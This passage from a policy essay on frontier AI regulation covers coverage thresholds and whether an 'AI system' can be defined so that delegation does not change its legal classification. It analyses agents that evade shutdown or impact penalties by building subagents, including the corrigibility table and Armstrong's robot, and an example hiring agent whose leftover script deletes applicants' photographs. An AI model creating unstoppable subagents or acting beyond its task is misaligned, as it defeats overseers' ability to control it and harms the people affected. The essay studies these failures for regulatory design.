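A covered company might still have to do paperwork for a harmless product, such as a spelling checker. How much this matters depends on the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure of a company's riskiest activities to inspections and licences like those for nuclear power plants, but don't choose between them. Occasional disclosure would add little work for a spelling checker, whereas requiring a licence for everything the company does would be hard to justify.

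The problem of small companies is more serious, and Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept it. They say that entity-based regulation might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, and that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules. California's legislature took a similar position in SB 53, acknowledging in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

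A spending test is also harder to verify than a revenue test, because companies would decide which projects count as covered research, partly based on each project's purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, citing experience in New York, that a law can fail if companies decide whether it applies to them. Regulators would probably need audited figures and a rule for projects with several purposes.

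### Combining company tests with model tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which the law would cover a whole developer once it trains a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations or at least $100 million in compute. The developer's duties would then extend to all its risky activities, including work with smaller models. SB 53 already has a similar trigger, so California could get much of this benefit by widening the duties. The law would still not cover the software giant in the table.

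The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would classify developers by both revenue and spending. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a "large" tier for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures, and a "very large" tier starting at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. Licensed outside reviewers would assess a very large developer's governance and practices as well as its plan for managing risks, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)) and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

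Requiring a company to pass both tests narrows the law. The new laboratory in the table spends $2 billion but would fall outside the bill's large tier because its revenue is $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, would go further by adding a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). SB 53 has no minimum revenue for that category.

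*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using several tests, any one of which would be enough to bring a company under regulation. One could measure general capability and others specific dangers, so a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model would be covered even if the model did badly on general benchmarks. Regulators with technical expertise could quickly exempt companies that were covered unnecessarily. This is the most promising way to cover small companies, though it brings back the difficulties of testing.

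Capability tests can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring the company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection, though they would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities. Government testing would reduce the problem. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop and update a capability-based definition. But testing each laboratory's model separately would still miss abilities that appear only when a vendor combines models.

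By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider how simple the definitions are, whether companies can tell in advance that they will be covered and whether outsiders can check. Counting affiliates' compute as well as their revenue would be sensible. So would including models that a large frontier developer distils from its frontier models, since the developer already knows which ones they are.

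## Can a system be defined so that delegation does not change the answer?

Counting affiliates' compute would close one gap in California's definitions, and counting distilled models would close another. A delegation-invariant definition, which gives the same answer however the work is arranged, would close all such gaps together. Such a definition is hard to write, as stating the requirement exactly shows.

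### The condition

A deployment can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are people, agents, models and programs. A call edge leads from each node to anything it starts, queries or writes. A control edge leads from each node to anything it can direct or stop. In the hiring example, call edges lead from the orchestrator to the five subagents, laboratory B's model and the script. Control edges lead from the recruiter to the orchestrator and from laboratory B to its own model.

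Some facts about the deployment don't depend on the layout of the graph:

- P, the principal and the purpose of the work
- R, the total resources, including money, compute, data and permissions
- E, the effects on the outside world, apart from any delay

Let C(G) be the legal classification of a deployment with graph G, such as "high-risk". Suppose somebody can turn G into another graph, G′, by splitting, merging, outsourcing or postponing steps. The definition is delegation-invariant if, for every such pair:

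P, R and E are the same for G and G′ ⇒ C(G) = C(G′)

Only the system's classification has to stay the same when it delegates. A sixth subagent adds a node to the graph, but this is harmless if the same duties still apply.

If people can reach any arrangement through these moves, C can depend only on P, R and E. If a definition depends on the number of agents or on which model does the work, some rearrangement will change its answer. Taken strictly, this also means the definition can't distinguish AI from people. A human resources department staffed only by clerks would count as an AI system if it had the same purpose, budget and results as the hiring agent.

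To avoid this, the condition has to cover only work passed among agents, models and the programs they write or start. But then an agent that pays a freelancer to read applications has moved that work outside the definition.

"The same resources" also has to allow some difference, since subagents usually use extra resources and training a distilled model takes additional compute. Suppose two deployments count as equivalent if their resources differ by no more than 10%. Ten successive 10% increases multiply the resources by about 2.6, and the classification has to stay the same at each step. With enough steps, a tiny deployment and an enormous one would have to be classified the same way. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every arrangement with one fixed version, such as the one the provider originally assessed.

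### An agent that can be switched off, and its subagents

AI safety researchers came to this problem by asking how to stop an agent that can create other agents. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The agent must also preserve their ability to do so "even as the system creates new subsystems or self-modifies", so it may create only corrigible agents.

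They test this requirement on an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has an ordinary goal, with value U_N, and a shutdown goal, with value U_S. If U_S is too low, the agent has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. A technique called utility indifference tries to remove both incentives by adding a correction, f, to the agent's score when someone presses the button:

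f(a) = expected U_N if nobody presses the button − expected U_S if somebody does

Here a is the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction makes the agent expect the same score either way, so it has no incentive to influence the button. Unfortunately, it also has no incentive to make sure its subagents stop.

Suppose the orchestrator can write a script that ignores shutdown commands or spend slightly longer on one that obeys them. With invented values, its choice looks like this:

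| | Script that ignores shutdown | Script that obeys shutdown |
| :- | :- | :- |
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 101 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody does | 0 | 1,000 |
| Correction f | 101 | −900 |
| Corrected score if somebody presses it | 101 | 100 |

The orchestrator prefers the script that nobody can stop because it saves one point of effort. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving is or how bad a failure to shut down would be. In their own example, an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

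The paper rejects adding an extra penalty for creating agents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still have a reason to look for something that does the same job but falls outside the penalty's definition. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown "at all costs" doesn't work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could stop.

Later work has made some progress. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that its own version of utility indifference also failed to preserve shutdown behavior in subagents. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a different design meets the requirement, under several assumptions about the agent and its environment. *Human Control* (2023) reports that a variant called causal indifference discourages an agent from building subagents that resist shutdown, but gives the agent no reason to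 keep the human properly informed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves the preservation of safety measures outside its scope.

These results concern idealised agents that maximise a score, and today's language models may not behave that way. The more general lesson for definitions is that a rule can work perfectly on one agent and have no effect on what that agent creates.

### How a subagent defeats a limit on power

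Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, found a similar problem with penalties meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful. One of these, attainable utility preservation, measures an agent's power by how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In its basic form, the penalty for an action is:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. An action that suddenly makes many goals easier to achieve therefore gets a large penalty.

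In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong imagines a robot that wants to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Some squares in the corridor would let it teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The robot's penalty depends on how quickly it could get to a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and avoids the penalty by zigzagging down the corridor so that it always stays two moves away.

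Suppose there are spare parts nearby, and the robot uses them to build a second robot and then stands still. The second robot steps onto a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The first robot is still two moves from a teleporter, so the penalty stays at zero, even though a machine it built can now go anywhere. The penalty measures the power of one agent, much as some laws measure the compute of one model.

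*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment from 2020, finds that when the comparison is with a world in which the agent had never acted, a subagent can often defeat a rule against gaining an ability, but not a rule that requires the agent to keep one. If the comparison is instead with doing nothing for just the latest step, subagents can defeat both kinds of rule.

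If the same pattern holds for organisations, a duty to keep deleted files recoverable should be harder to evade than a limit on how many files each agent may delete. The recruiter could get around the limit by starting more agents, but it would still need backups to meet the duty.

Armstrong also points out that the first robot has to give up some control over the second. If it could order the second robot to the red button, its power would increase and the penalty would return. This is a problem for definitions that depend on control, because the robot escapes the penalty by giving up control.

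Commenters disagreed about how serious the problem is. One said it arises because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from humans, and suspected that a robust measure would need detailed knowledge of its surroundings, just as people consider a child's age when deciding who is responsible for a broken vase. Another replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that questions of responsibility are a distraction. A later fix measures the agent's power to achieve its own main goal, which removes much of what the agent gains from a subagent that holds it back, but the penalty still disappears whenever the agent does nothing.

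A rule could instead target subagents, but it would have to define them. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. In *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* (2016), he considers measuring how much information a subagent processes. In his example, a robot has to find a paperclip behind one of 100 doors and can open only one. Picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, but a robot that can understand an announcement of the right door always succeeds, so it is clearly doing some of the work of an agent.

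By that measure the hiring script is barely a subagent, since it only compares dates and runs fixed commands, yet it can still delete every photograph in a folder. Armstrong expected the approach to fail on its own, and warned that an imperfect definition gives an agent a reason to build a system that the definition just fails to cover.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by making "start a new process" an explicit action. Its mathematical model of the world lists every active subagent, and each new subagent inherits its parent's safety values, which take priority over the task. These values are deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible changes.

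This handles ordinary subagents well. The new process can be source code, so the list would also include the hiring script, but a fixed script can't hold values in any useful sense. Laboratory B's model inherits nothing, because the orchestrator calls it without starting it. The value against irreversible changes uses the one-step comparison that Armstrong's robot defeats, so the other values probably provide much of the protection.

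Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent that somebody has tampered with, whether it will ever break these rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a script that breaks the rules only after the last checked step would pass.

### Everything a run causes

Under the widest definition, the system is one run, everything that run starts, calls or writes, everything those things start, call or write in turn, and so on. It includes the subagents, laboratory B's model and the script, however many layers separate them from the orchestrator.

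If the set also includes whatever its members influence, it can connect agents that never called each other. In UK AISI's July test, one agent left instructions on GitHub that later agents used, so those runs would count as connected. The set would also include GitHub, and arguably the maintainer who refused the malicious code.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the usual theoretical agent, which exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment, from an agent that is part of the world it acts on and may start intelligent subsystems of its own. There is no clear point where a chain of causes leaves the second kind of agent, so there is no obvious place to stop tracing it.

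*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) offers a narrower causal test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the command for rejecting applicants invited them to an interview instead. An orchestrator that knew this would choose another command, but the script would run as before, so the script is not an agent under this test. But the orchestrator would have written a different script, which is a good reason to trace the script's actions back to it. The test helps to find the agents in a graph, but it doesn't establish which of them belong to one system.

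Defining a system by causation also fails to join the work if the recruiter reads, scores and rejects applications in three separate sessions, because none of the sessions causes another. Their common cause is the recruiter, but a system that included everything the recruiter caused would also contain the payroll run and everything else the recruiter did that day.

### Everything under one locus of control

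A definition based on control includes whatever one person or organisation can direct. Entity-based regulation works this way for a single company. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, give a formal version for organisations built from AI agents. (The "space" in the title has nothing to do with astronomy.) A component x is inside the organisation if:

Inside(x) = PolicyControl(x) ∧ StopControl(x) ∧ WitnessCoverage(x)

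A component is inside the system only if the organisation can set rules for it, stop it, and guarantee a record of any action that matters outside the system. Components that the organisation can reach through a checkpoint but doesn't fully control are "boundary-coupled". For the recruiter, the subagents are probably inside and laboratory B's model is boundary-coupled. The script is inside only if the recruiter's server records what it does.

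If a law imposed duties only on components inside the system, the requirement for records would let the recruiter escape those duties by turning off its logs. Romanchuk and Bondar avoid this problem because they treat being inside the system as a standard for an organisation to meet, and they still require boundary-coupled components to go through the checkpoint. A legal definition would have to depend on what the recruiter could have recorded and stopped, whether or not it did.

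Control may also belong to several parties. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for a principal, from its ownership, which includes the power to shut it down. A vendor may own and operate an agent while a customer holds the mandate. If the hiring agent runs on the vendor's servers, for example, the recruiter can withdraw the agent's authority and the vendor can switch it off.

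### All linked acts that serve one purpose

The European Commission's draft guidelines already group the linked actions of several agents by purpose when deciding whether they are high-risk. A general definition of a system would include every act that serves the same purpose for the same principal. It would treat the recruiter's three sessions, even under different accounts, and the script's rejections a week later as one system.

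But a definition limited to acts that serve the purpose would exclude the worst thing the agent did, which was to delete the photographs, because deleting them does nothing to fill a vacancy. The definition would also have to include side effects, meaning anything that happens because of an act done for that purpose. The script existed to reject late applicants, so its deletions would then count. This brings back a causal test, though a narrower one.

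People can also describe a purpose at different levels of generality. The recruiter may be screening applications, filling a vacancy or running a business. "Screening applications" might exclude the script, while "running a business" includes the office heating. Arora and colleagues recommend writing down the delegated goal before deployment, along with the required outputs, the criteria for success and the conditions under which the agent must stop. A court could consult this document, which would be hard to rewrite after an accident. But the vendor would write it and could make the goal as narrow as it liked.

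### All the authority and reach an agent can acquire

The definitions above mostly look at what a system does. Romanchuk and Bondar also consider what it could do next. They define its reach roughly as follows:

Reach_H(s) = every sequence of outside actions that some permitted strategy could produce from state s within H steps

The eight listed kinds of outside action include spending money, sending messages, running programs, starting new agents and connecting to other systems. Any change to a system's permissions, tools, agents or connections needs a recorded decision in advance, even if nothing outside has changed yet.

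In their example, an agent installs a tool for making payments and obtains a credential for releasing software, but uses neither. A monitor that checks only for external effects would detect nothing, but their rules already require approval at this point. In the hiring example, the orchestrator would need approval when it first got permission to delete files or schedule programs, early enough to save the photographs. The Algorithmic Corporation uses a more limited form of the same idea, since it is responsible for acts under its certificate.

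Under this definition, replacing the orchestrator's model with a distilled one doesn't change the orchestrator's reach, because its permissions stay the same. That is an advantage when the change is irrelevant, as it is here. It is also a weakness, because a far more capable model with the same permissions would have the same reach, even though it might find much more damaging ways to use them.

Reach isn't fully invariant to delegation, because it has a limit, H, on the number of steps. If H is 2, an orchestrator that deletes a file directly stays within the limit, since that takes one step. If it instead starts a subagent, which connects to the storage company and then deletes the file, the sequence takes three steps and exceeds the limit, even though the outcome is the same. Limiting calendar time instead of steps would fix this, but it would still exclude a script scheduled to run after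 the deadline.

The rules also produce many events to review, because Romanchuk and Bondar deliberately count every structural change, including harmless ones. A Claude Code workflow can start 1,000 agents in one run, and each start changes the graph. If staff can review 200 such events a day, one run creates five days of work. Automatic approval would help, but much would then depend on who writes the approval rules. The paper also assumes that its list of outside actions is complete, and it doesn't predict what happens when models from different companies delegate to each other.

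### The five rearrangements compared

The table shows whether each definition gives the same answer after the hiring agent's work moves. The causation and authority definitions start from one run, and the control and purpose definitions start from the recruiter. An asterisk marks answers that follow fairly directly from Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions or the Commission's draft. The rest are judgements about how each definition would apply, and some are open to dispute.

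| Change | Causation | Control | Purpose | Authority and reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Start subagents | Same | Same, if the recruiter can direct, stop and record them* | Same* | Same, unless the extra steps exceed the limit* |
| Call an outside model | Same; B's model is included | Changes; the recruiter can't stop or inspect B's model* | Same, if B's scores materially influence the decision* | Same, if the connection to B counts as part of the agent's reach* |
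| Split the task among separate accounts | Changes; no session causes another | Same; the recruiter controls every account | Same, if somebody can link the accounts | Changes if each account gets its own assessment |
| Distil a smaller model | Same, if it does the same work | Same, if the recruiter has equal control over it | Same | Same; permissions don't depend on the weights* |
| Leave a program behind | Same; the deletions are included | Same only if the recruiter can still direct, stop and record it* | Same for the rejections; the deletions count only as side effects | Same only if the script runs within the limit* |

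No column is the same in every row. Purpose comes closest, but it depends on information that is hard to obtain. The recruiter knows why it opened three accounts, but the companies hosting them may not know that all three belong to the same recruiter.

Combining definitions helps. For example, a system could include everything that the recruiter's request causes through acts meant to carry it out. This definition covers the separate accounts, laboratory B's model, the script and the deletions, and it leaves out the payroll run. It still includes much that most people wouldn't call part of a hiring agent.

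### Where to stop

Suppose 200 people apply. The orchestrator emails them through a mail provider and reads their files from a storage company. Some applicants ask former managers for references. All of this happens because of the recruiter's request and helps to fill the vacancy, so the combined definition needs a cut-off. Without one, it includes the mail provider, the storage company, the applicants and their former managers.

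A foreseeability standard would exclude consequences that nobody could reasonably have expected. The vendor should expect an agent with a scheduler to schedule programs, but might not expect one of those programs to delete family photographs. The standard has to be what a careful vendor would have foreseen, because if it were what this vendor actually foresaw, a vendor that did no testing would have the smallest system. Even a careful vendor may find it harder to foresee what three companies' models will do together than what one model will do alone, so splitting the work can still change the answer.

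A control cut-off would exclude the mail provider and the storage company, which seems right. It would also exclude laboratory B's model and reward a recruiter for giving up the ability to stop its own script, just as Armstrong's robot benefits from giving up control of the robot it builds.

A cut-off based on benefit is harder to escape by rearranging the work, because the recruiter gains from a filled vacancy whether one agent or ten filled it. But the recruiter gained nothing from deleting the photographs. The deletions would count if a court considered the benefit from the whole task, but laboratory B and the storage company also benefit from that task through their fees. The court would then have to decide how direct a benefit needs to be.

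Foreseeability and control both depend partly on how the work is arranged, so using either one loses some of the invariance that the wide definition was meant to provide. Judging control at the moment of delegation would lose less. The test would be whether the recruiter or vendor could have prevented the act by withholding a permission or connection, even if neither could stop it later. The script would then stay in the system after everyone had lost track of it, and so would laboratory B's model, because the vendor chose to connect it. The former managers would be excluded, because the recruiter never gave them anything it could have withheld.

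The recruiter could have prevented everything by not buying the agent, so the test has to be limited to what the recruiter or vendor could have prevented with reasonable effort. People will disagree about what is reasonable. Soares and colleagues left a similar question open when they asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its subagents under control. Refusing permission to delete files would have taken the recruiter almost no effort, but checking every outside service that the orchestrator might find during a run could take more work than the agent saves.
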